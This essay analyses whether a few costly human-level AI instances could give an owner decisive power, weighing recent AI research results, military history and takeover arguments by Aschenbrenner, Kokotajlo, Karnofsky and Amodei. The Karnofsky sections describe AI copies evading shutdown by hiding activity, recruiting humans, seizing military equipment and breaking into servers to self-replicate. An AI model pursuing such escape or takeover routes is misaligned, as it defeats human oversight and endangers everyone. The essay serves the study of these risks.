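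Agent-hours are difficult to convert into human hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, which is five times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's estimate. If one token of output equals one token of human thought, the run was equivalent to about 2,200 working years. At GPT-5's rate of token use on software tasks, it was equivalent to only 65 to 650. Much of the text was messages between agents (2.7 million of them), and presumably a lot of it was repetition or dead ends.

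The agents were also far better at mathematics than an ordinary professional, so the table probably understates how long human-level instances would need. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and another 440 years of work by average mathematicians might well have produced nothing.

The totals leave out human work too. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when the Euler result made it look promising. They also had Codex, the company's coding agent, collect each group's most useful insights, which they passed to the other groups. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realising that the outside force, which is in the official version of the problem but which most experts ignored, might make the equations break down. OpenAI's proof uses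 such a force.

It is also unclear how much of the enzyme discovery the AI made alone. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave only "high-level direction". But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. If he is right, his team had apparently reached the same result without anything like 950 agents.

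In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had their agents search data covering 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for one family of enzymes. This search was largely an additive task. Ordinary software finds only the features it is programmed to find, but Claude noticed the new system by reading the DNA itself and spotting a strange repeating pattern. A single instance could have noticed the pattern, but only if it had been looking at the right stretch of DNA.

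### Results from a few instances

The Euler result is good evidence that a small group of agents can be powerful, since ten agents might have managed it in a few weeks. It would also remain affordable if human-level AI were very expensive. If the Euler agents wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost around $7,000 at GPT-5's price. At 10,000 times that price, they would cost about $70 million, which a government could easily pay. The Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $13 billion instead of $1.3 million.

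The attack on the HAWK signature scheme took only a group of agents and $100,000. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a single Claude session designed binders for several targets at once. Binders are proteins that latch tightly onto another molecule, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch used to take experts months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs in its laboratory, thought Claude had matched or even surpassed expert designers at using the available tools. The session had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of chip time to run those tools, equivalent to a small data centre with about 260 chips working continuously.

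The year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is harder to classify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 by working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. At ten tokens a line, thirteen of OpenAI's agents could have produced that much text in 88 hours, but finding the proof must have taken much more work.

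These examples all come from successful searches. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in its September effort, more than twice what it used on Navier–Stokes. Someone looking for a breakthrough weapon would also need compute for the research directions that failed, and wouldn't have a list of famous problems to start from.

### From a design to a fielded weapon

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but most weapons need physical tests, which can take years.

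Protein design is an intermediate case. In November 2026 OpenAI had its general-purpose GPT-6 models design binders for five targets, and UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs worked. A laboratory had to make and measure the proteins to find out which ones. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁰). An 11% success rate is therefore excellent when a laboratory can test 20 designs together. But if each test were a new missile that took a year to build and fly, and they were tested one at a time, the first success would take about nine years on average.

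More attempts also wouldn't fix some of the failures. More than 20% of Claude's designs worked overall, but the share for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Even a protein that binds perfectly is only a first step towards a drug, which still has to be safe and work in patients.

Good simulations can replace some tests. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without a test explosion since 1992, partly by relying on simulations. But it checks those simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and nobody has comparable data for a new kind of weapon.

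Skipping tests can be disastrous. Before the Second World War, the US Navy hardly tested its new Mark 14 torpedo, which had a secret magnetic detonator, because torpedoes were expensive. In combat it ran about ten feet too deep, the magnetic detonator often went off early or not at all, and the backup detonator tended to break on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, and submarine crews tracked them down by firing torpedoes through nets and at an underwater cliff. The Navy didn't have a reliable torpedo until almost two years after Pearl Harbor. A better designer might have foreseen one or two of these faults, but finding all three without firing the torpedo would have been much harder.

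After testing, a weapon still has to be manufactured and people trained to use it. Lockheed's first stealth prototype flew in 1977, the F-117 flew in 1981, and the first aircraft were ready for combat in 1983. Six years was fast for a new aircraft, and Lockheed already had engineers, factories and a secret airfield to use, but it was still far longer than the weeks Overholser's program had taken.

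Secrecy makes training with a new weapon worse. In the 1860s France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy that few soldiers had trained with it when war with Prussia began in 1870. French commanders mostly used it like a cannon, at long range, where the Prussian artillery could destroy it. It might have been very effective alongside the infantry. A government that let only a few AI instances and a few trusted officers know about a weapon would risk misusing it in the same way.

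### Copying and countermeasures

Navier–Stokes also shows how little a rival needs to know. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 because its researchers had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it had a solution four days later. The rumour wasn't even right. It concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who at that point had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work. (It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.)

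Other states might also decide that the search was worthwhile if they heard a rumour that a rival had found a breakthrough weapon, and those with thousands of AI instances could search faster than the owner of ten. A physical weapon would take them longer to copy than a proof because they would need their own tests and factories, but the inventor is slowed down by the same requirements.

Countering a weapon can be much cheaper than copying it. During the Second World War, British scientists realised that bombers could blind German radar by dropping strips of metal foil. German scientists had the same idea, and for a while neither country used it, for fear of revealing it to the other. When the British finally dropped foil over Hamburg in July 1943, it worked extremely well. Within weeks the Germans were using foil against British radar, and by early 1944 many of their night fighters carried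 a new radar that the British strips hardly affected. Foil was nearly an ideal breakthrough for a small group of thinkers, since it was cheap, easy to make and usable by every bomber at once, but its best effects lasted only a few months.

A biological weapon would need less manufacturing than almost any other weapon, because a pathogen multiplies by itself. Aschenbrenner suggests that North Korea's biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by its small circle of top scientists. He imagines the programme using millions of superintelligences, but a few expert-level instances could also partly ease that limit. The danger would be terrible, which is a strong reason to guard even small numbers of expert instances. But a biological weapon would be a poor route to domination, because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it and nuclear-armed victims could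 still retaliate.

### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

The researchers might improve every military technology instead of looking for a single decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it, but the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided weapons, early stealth, better sensors and better tank sights, and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

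To estimate how many researchers it would take to create a 25-year lead like that, suppose the United States had 100,000 scientists and engineers working on weapons, which is probably too few for the 1980s. Over 25 years, they would have done 2.5 million person-years of work. If only 1% of that was thinking that really mattered, 25,000 person-years remain. Ten human-equivalents would need 2,500 years to do that much, or 25 years if each were as productive as 100 engineers, which is as long as the lead itself. At ordinary human productivity, the 700 human-equivalents left after a 10,000-fold penalty would need 36 years. Epoch's full 7 million could in principle finish in about a day, and progress would then depend on the speed of test ranges and factories.

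Aschenbrenner would probably accept most of this, since he has in mind up to billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than any human. He also writes that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere. The owner of a few human-level instances would be unlikely to lead in more than one or two technologies, so by his reasoning rivals could compensate.

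He does say that the first superintelligences might give a decisive advantage even before anyone deployed them widely, for example by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. But this depends on their being far better than human hackers, which a human-level system by definition is not.

### What Biddle found in the same war

Technology alone also probably does not explain why the coalition won the Gulf War with so few losses. It lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a twentieth of the German loss rate in the invasions of Poland and France. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that losses this low required both better weapons and Iraqi incompetence.

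The Iraqis made basic mistakes. Many crews parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps couldn't stop a tank shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis also often posted no lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. At the battle of 73 Easting, American tanks came out of a sandstorm and destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade that didn't know they were there. The Americans could see through the sand because they had thermal sights, which detect heat. They would have seen much less through those sights if the enemy had been well hidden and expecting them.

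Biddle used a computer simulation of the battle of 73 Easting to test what kept American losses low. Losses rose sharply when he removed the Iraqi mistakes, and they also rose when he removed the Americans' technical advantages. In the real war, US Marines also had very low losses, though they fought in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960 that lacked the newest sights and armour. If new inventions were the whole explanation, the Marines should have had much higher losses.

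At the American army's National Training Center in California, a resident force played the Soviet army, using equipment meant to represent older Soviet models. This force, which knew the ground and practised constantly, regularly beat visiting American units in mock battles.

The technological gap was also less than 20 to 30 years in some important areas. The Republican Guard's best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service in 1973, seven years before the American M1 entered service. Much of the rest of Iraq's equipment was far older. Guided weapons made up only about 8% of the bombs the Americans dropped. The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, which required thousands of aircraft and crews.

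So the Gulf War is mostly evidence for the value of a large force that has good equipment and knows how to use it. The United States had spent nearly two decades after Vietnam rebuilding its army, and it sent more than 1,800 of its newer M1A1 tanks. The Iraqi army would probably still have lost if it had been given the blueprints for all these weapons in 1989. Biddle's argument also implies that a technological lead helps most against an unskilled enemy, and a bid for world domination would have to succeed against the world's most skilled armies. Even the 1991 victory was limited, since Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years.

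A few instances could do more good by improving the software in weapons that an army already has and knows how to use. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers, almost a tenth of the coalition's dead. The Patriot missile battery that should have protected them had been running for more than 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown until the system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Programmers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day. AI instances could look for such mistakes in every weapon an army owns and save many lives. But this correction didn't decide the war, which the coalition was already winning easily.

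## Whether a few instances could soon become many

Ten instances would need centuries to do the thinking behind a decisive lead in weapons, while millions could in principle do it in days. So it matters how long an owner would be limited to ten. If the limit lasts only a year or two, the few instances matter mainly for what they do in that time, which might include helping to increase their number.

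The owner could get more instances if prices fell, if it bought more computing power, or if the instances did AI research that made them cheaper to run.

### Falling prices

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, guessed that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by a bit less than a factor of ten each year. If it fell by a full factor of ten each year, work that costs $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord expected each halving of the price to bring in new groups of users, so that society would encounter human-level AI gradually.

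The time a price takes to fall is

years = log(starting price ÷ final price) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If a skilled professional costs about $100 an hour, the AI reaches that price after:

| Yearly fall in price | Starting at $10,000 an hour | Starting at $1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50-fold | 14 months | 28 months |

Past falls have often been faster than tenfold. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. (The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.)

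The closest precedent for a very expensive instance is the preview of o3 that wrote an encyclopaedia's worth of text to solve one puzzle. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, estimated that the preview cost about $4,500 per puzzle in December 2024. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less. But a computer can mark these puzzles, so developers could train models on similar ones. The price of good war planning may therefore fall more slowly.

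Ord warned that the tenfold price falls will stop at some point, and nobody knows where. The price could stall while the AI is still too expensive for almost every task. Wiblin replied that human brains use far less energy than the chips do, which suggests the price could fall much further. Ord agreed, but thought this might take a breakthrough, because language models also learn very inefficiently from data.

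But the price could probably fall far below 10,000 times that of GPT-5. Developers can train the gains from long reasoning into a new model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, and they would have a strong incentive to try.

### Buying more compute

The owner could also rent more chips while the price was still high. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that this would happen quickly. Suppose one company has an AI that can replace skilled people in any remote job. The company can earn more from a chip than any other customer of the cloud providers, so it outbids them all, spends the revenue on more chips, and continues until its AI is running on most of the world's computing power. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, but the chips run human-level AI whichever company wins.

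Others in the discussion expected this to take longer. Customers need time to decide to hire an AI, and cloud providers have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts. A government might also refuse to run its most important AI on machines it didn't own.

A bigger problem with applying Byrnes's argument to very expensive instances is that it only works if an instance earns more than it costs. At $10,000 an hour, an instance that does the job of a $100-an-hour engineer loses $9,900 an hour, and renting more chips increases the loss. The company would only want more instances for jobs in which an hour's work is worth more than $10,000, and it might run out of those fairly soon. The argument starts to work for the engineering job once the price falls below $100 an hour. So the company can't end the shortage by bidding for more chips until falling prices have already ended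 most of it.

Governments don't have to make a profit. At $10,000 an hour, a human-equivalent working 2,000 hours a year costs $20 million, so $100 billion would pay for 5,000 of them for a year. Running that many would take at least twice as many chips as OpenAI had for running models in 2025. At $1 million an hour, the same money would pay for 50.

A company could also use the revenue from its ordinary models to pay for a few human-level instances. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That pace may not have lasted. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in the two months to the end of November.

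Eight times the revenue doesn't buy eight times the chips, because the extra chips have to be manufactured first. Wiblin expected that if running models became the main cost, much of the profit would go to the companies that sell the hardware. Even with eight times the chips, an owner of seven instances would have only 56. A couple of years of falling prices would do much more than an eightfold increase in chips to offset a penalty of 10,000.

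### How much a few AI researchers would speed up research

A participant in the discussion with Byrnes accepted that the first human-level AI might use an enormous amount of inference compute, but expected that to last only hours or days. They reasoned that such an inefficient system must have many easy improvements left, which it could find itself. Another participant thought adding the system would be more like adding one Einstein to the field, which might make research 1.2 times as fast. They pointed out that AI companies already employ some of the world's best researchers, who don't produce huge improvements in a few days.

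A simple model helps to judge between these views:

research speed ∝ (effective researchers)^λ

Here λ is a number below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed. They duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers and adds 30 instances that are each worth ten of them. It then has the equivalent of 3,300 researchers. If λ is 0.5, its speed rises by a factor of

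(3,300 ÷ 3,000)^0.5 ≈ 1.05

or about 5%. To double its speed, the company would need four times as many effective researchers, which means adding 9,000 human-equivalents.

| Human-equivalents added to 3,000 researchers | Research speed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.001 times |
| 300 | 1.05 times |
| 700 | 1.11 times |
| 9,000 | 2 times |
| 240,000 | 9 times |

(The last row is roughly what OpenAI could have run in 2025 if AI had cost as much as an engineer.)

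Nobody knows λ very precisely. If it is 0.7, the 30 instances speed up research by 7%, and doubling the speed takes about 5,000 extra human-equivalents. If it is 0.3, the speedup is 3%, and doubling the speed takes about 27,000.

One Einstein-level instance would have to be worth 1,320 ordinary researchers to make the company 1.2 times as fast. This is conceivable, because a way to run models more cheaply can be reused, and a very good idea can be worth more than a thousand people's routine work. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But an instance that is only as good as a skilled professional is no more likely to have the next such idea than any of the 3,000 people already at the company.

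### Experiments need the same chips

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter about equally:

research speed ∝ (effective researchers)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

The 30 instances raise the effective number of researchers by 10%. If running them takes more than about 9% of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments, they slow research down.

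Very expensive instances could easily take that much. At a 10,000-fold penalty, the chips OpenAI used for inference in 2025 would have supported about 700 human-equivalents, so 300 would have needed 43% of them. If OpenAI had taken that compute from training and research, it would have had about a third less for that work, and by Cotra's formula its research would have run about 15% slower. If it had taken the chips from its customers instead, it would have lost revenue.

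The strongest argument that a few instances could soon become many is that the gains compound. Suppose the company starts with 300 human-equivalents and has enough compute for experiments. Suppose also that the price of running a copy would fall tenfold a year without the AI's help, and that each fall lets the company run proportionally more copies on the same chips. With λ at 0.5, the first tenfold fall takes a little over ten months instead of twelve. The company then has 3,000 human-equivalents, and the second fall takes about six months. By then it has 30,000, and its research is more than three times as fast as with people alone.

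The model tends to overstate the pace of progress because it leaves out that each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Even so, the few instances save less than two months in the first year, and almost all the acceleration comes after they have become many.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have found

The best evidence on AI's contribution to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied internal performance data, staffing, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

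METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

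The estimate is quite uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Still, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next.)

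Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the team, estimates how much extra labour this speed-up would take:

1. A model's ability depends on the compute used to train it as well as on better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
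3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount by now.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times. For a company with 3,000 researchers, a tenfold increase in effective labour is like adding 27,000 people.

Cotra adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. It is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. A few expensive instances would be a poor substitute, because they might work at human speed or slower and could help only a few researchers at a time.

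Anthropic's speed-up came from AI use throughout the company. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. This resembles the secret internal use that worries Ord, except that Anthropic seems to have spread the compute across a lot of ordinary research.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October 2026, the month of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The technology news site Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and more investment in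 the organisation.

A few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could be a major factor even in a steady trend. Things may also have changed in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic than the data justified. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but Google DeepMind was measuring its own progress, while METR was an outsider at Anthropic.

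Neither company tested what a handful of instances can do. Google DeepMind found that AI can write most of a company's code without changing the company's rate of progress, so it is hard to believe that 30 instances would transform a company.

### Kokotajlo's argument that a lead of months could be decisive

An owner might not need many instances for long if it got them before anyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no single winner. He accepted the comparison but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. His argument was about projects whose AI keeps improving, and it runs roughly as follows:

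1. At several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. New kinds of warship, for example, repeatedly made the best existing fleets obsolete.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. A leading project can keep such a lead, because it can use everyone else's published ideas while hoarding its own.

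The fourth step is a reply to the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose every project can use 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and its nearest rival has 50. The leader can then use more ideas than any other project, even if it discovered only a small fraction of them.

Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution by restricting exports of its machines and expertise, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for a much shorter time.

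A few months later he realised that the fourth step was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. None of the commenters who had criticised it had spotted this mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose a rival discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year and can discover those 300 in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the leader now needs a three-year lead to dominate, which means having 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks. A 30-year lead at the old speed would have required the same number, so faster progress hasn't made it any easier to dominate.

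The review compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents progress that everyone shares. Kokotajlo gives the example of a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research.

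He accepted the first three steps and still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a fast period lasting several years. A few human-level instances that sped up one company's research by 5% would hardly change its share.

The first step is also less convincing now. New warships could once make older ones obsolete, but a 30-year lead gives much less advantage over an opponent with a nuclear deterrent, as North Korea shows.

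### Leaks, imitation and distillation

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. If research runs ten times as fast, a secret that takes a year to steal may be out of date by what used to be ten years of progress.

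However, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. A spy already inside might deliver new secrets within days.

Ord pointed out that the weights are less worth stealing while running costs stay high. A method for making the instances cheaper to run would be much more useful to steal, since it might fit on a few pages and would reduce the thief's costs as well. Once the owner has used this method and can run many instances, the weights also become more attractive to thieves.

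Rivals can often catch up without stealing anything. A mistaken rumour was enough to start OpenAI working on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company reported critical hacking abilities in its Astra model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin noted that three or four leading models were already roughly equal. He and Ord expected inference scaling to help keep the market competitive, because a new company could spend less on training before it had anything to sell.

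Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to catch up. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on 1,000 questions and a Google model's reasoning and answers to them. The training took less than half an hour on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The open model was already good, so the 1,000 examples mostly trained it to use abilities it already had.

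Rivals can distil a model only if they can get its outputs. An owner that used a few instances in secret would give rivals nothing to copy, and could distil the instances into a cheaper model of its own. Byrnes's way out of the shortage is to sell access and use the money to buy more chips, but this would also give rivals training data, making it harder to keep a lead.

Secrecy can also hide how far ahead the owner is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published the review in November, so a rival relying on public information would have learned of this possibility more than three months late. That delay is a large part of the shortest lead that Kokotajlo considered.

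When prices fall, they usually fall for everyone. If better chips and published methods reduce the cost of an instance tenfold, an owner of ten instances can run 100, but a rival a few months behind will soon be able to do the same. The owner's monopoly lasts only until the first rival can afford an instance. That may be long enough to find a flaw in widely used software, but is far too short to build a new kind of aircraft. Byrnes expects that nothing in such a period will have much effect on what follows, even if one company has far more than a few instances. He thinks the company will try to beat benchmarks, do some science, make money and hold many serious meetings with government officials.

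## The case that advantage comes from mass deployment

The best-known arguments that AI could overpower everyone are based on what an enormous AI workforce could do. Some of them work even if the AI is no smarter than people, so they are a good test of how much depends on the number of AIs alone.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made the clearest argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He was writing about AI systems that conspire against humanity, but an owner whose copies obeyed orders would have the same workforce. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had worried about a superintelligence that could out-think everybody. Karnofsky thought that human ability would be enough:

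1. The first human-level AI can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training it takes far more compute than running it.
3. The computers that trained it can therefore run several hundred million copies for a year.
4. The copies earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so there are soon billions.
5. A population of skilled workers on that scale, acting together, could defeat the rest of humanity.

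For the third step, Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The number of operations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year, which is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

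People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky expected the copies to avoid this by recruiting human allies, hiding what they were doing on company machines, or taking over military equipment, until they had a safe base from which to build more. A government that owned the copies would already have such a base.

He also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could dominate. He replied that the AIs might all side with each other against people. That doesn't show that one owner could dominate, because the rivals' copies would be working for the rivals.

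### What remains with a hundred copies

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. If there were only a hundred of them, they would be about as threatening as a medium-sized government hacking unit, and civilisation has survived several of those.

The number of copies affects income just as much. If each copy earned $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, 300 million copies would earn $60 trillion, more than half of world economic output (though wages would fall long before that). A hundred copies would earn $20 million. If they cost $10,000 an hour each to run, they would lose money, as in Byrnes's scenario, so the fourth step would never begin.

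In an appendix to his essay, Karnofsky supposes that people deliberately give human-level AI only a tiny part of the world's computing power. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and make money. Together they could rent more servers until the AI had an enormous number of copies.

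So even in this scenario, a few instances win only by making many copies of themselves, which they can do only because each copy needs little computing power. If a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, one of the H100 chips in Epoch AI's estimate could run about two. If it needs 10,000 times as much, one copy would take about 4,000 chips. Stealing that much computing power unnoticed would be difficult and would add only one worker.

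### The reply that numbers are not critical

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers of AIs. The author holds this view weakly and has three main reasons for it.

One difficulty is that nobody knows how to manage so many AI workers. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of them could be useful. Mining robots or surveillance drones might be easy to organise, but office workers have to do tasks in the right order without disrupting each other's work. According to the essay, however, scientific research may be easier to divide up, and some AIs could supervise others.

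Inventions also take time to become products. A new medicine can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while the first owner of human-level AI might have a monopoly for only six months to two years.

The last reason is political. If the United States and China are racing each other, both may put their AI in hardened secret sites and give it military work. An AI that wanted a safe base could then get one from its own government.

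The first two reasons suggest that the last hundred million copies would add little, but not that the first hundred would be enough. The author still has in mind a population of perhaps 1 to 10 million. The political reason matters for an AI trying to escape its owner, but it doesn't apply to a government that owns the AI, since the government built the site.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) considers AIs that are superhuman as well as numerous. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country of 50 million people appears, all of them far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and thinking ten times as fast as we do. Amodei thinks this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world. If one state's military owned it and nobody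 else had anything similar, he thinks the result would be like a war between humans and mice.

He lists four tools that a government could use to seize power with such a workforce. Three of them clearly need mass deployment. Millions or billions of armed drones would each carry their own AI. Surveillance systems would read billions of conversations. Propaganda agents would get to know individual citizens and change their opinions over months or years. If human-level agents spent an hour a week with each of 100 million adults, that alone would take the equivalent of 2.5 million full-time human workers.

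The fourth tool is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", which a few instances could supply. One man, Otto von Bismarck, did unite Germany, but he did it with the Prussian army, which won three wars between 1864 and 1871. Afterwards he tried to avoid further wars because he expected the other powers to ally against Germany.

Amodei isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against his imaginary country. It might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. This is one of the better answers to the problem of second strikes, but it would take more labour than almost any other plan anyone has proposed, so seven instances couldn't attempt it.

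### RAND's model of a widening lead

Karnofsky and Amodei describe a huge workforce but don't explain how its owner stays ahead. Tobias Sytsma models this in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead, so the gap keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

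- *x*, the gap in technology quality, or how good each side's AI is
- *z*, the gap in deployment, or how much of the economy's work the AI does
- *h*, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power

The leader starts with a temporary advantage. Once that has faded, and if there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The λ terms are usually negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology and learns to use it. A λ of −0.14 halves a gap about every five years. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps widen when

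βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, so even a small lead grows.

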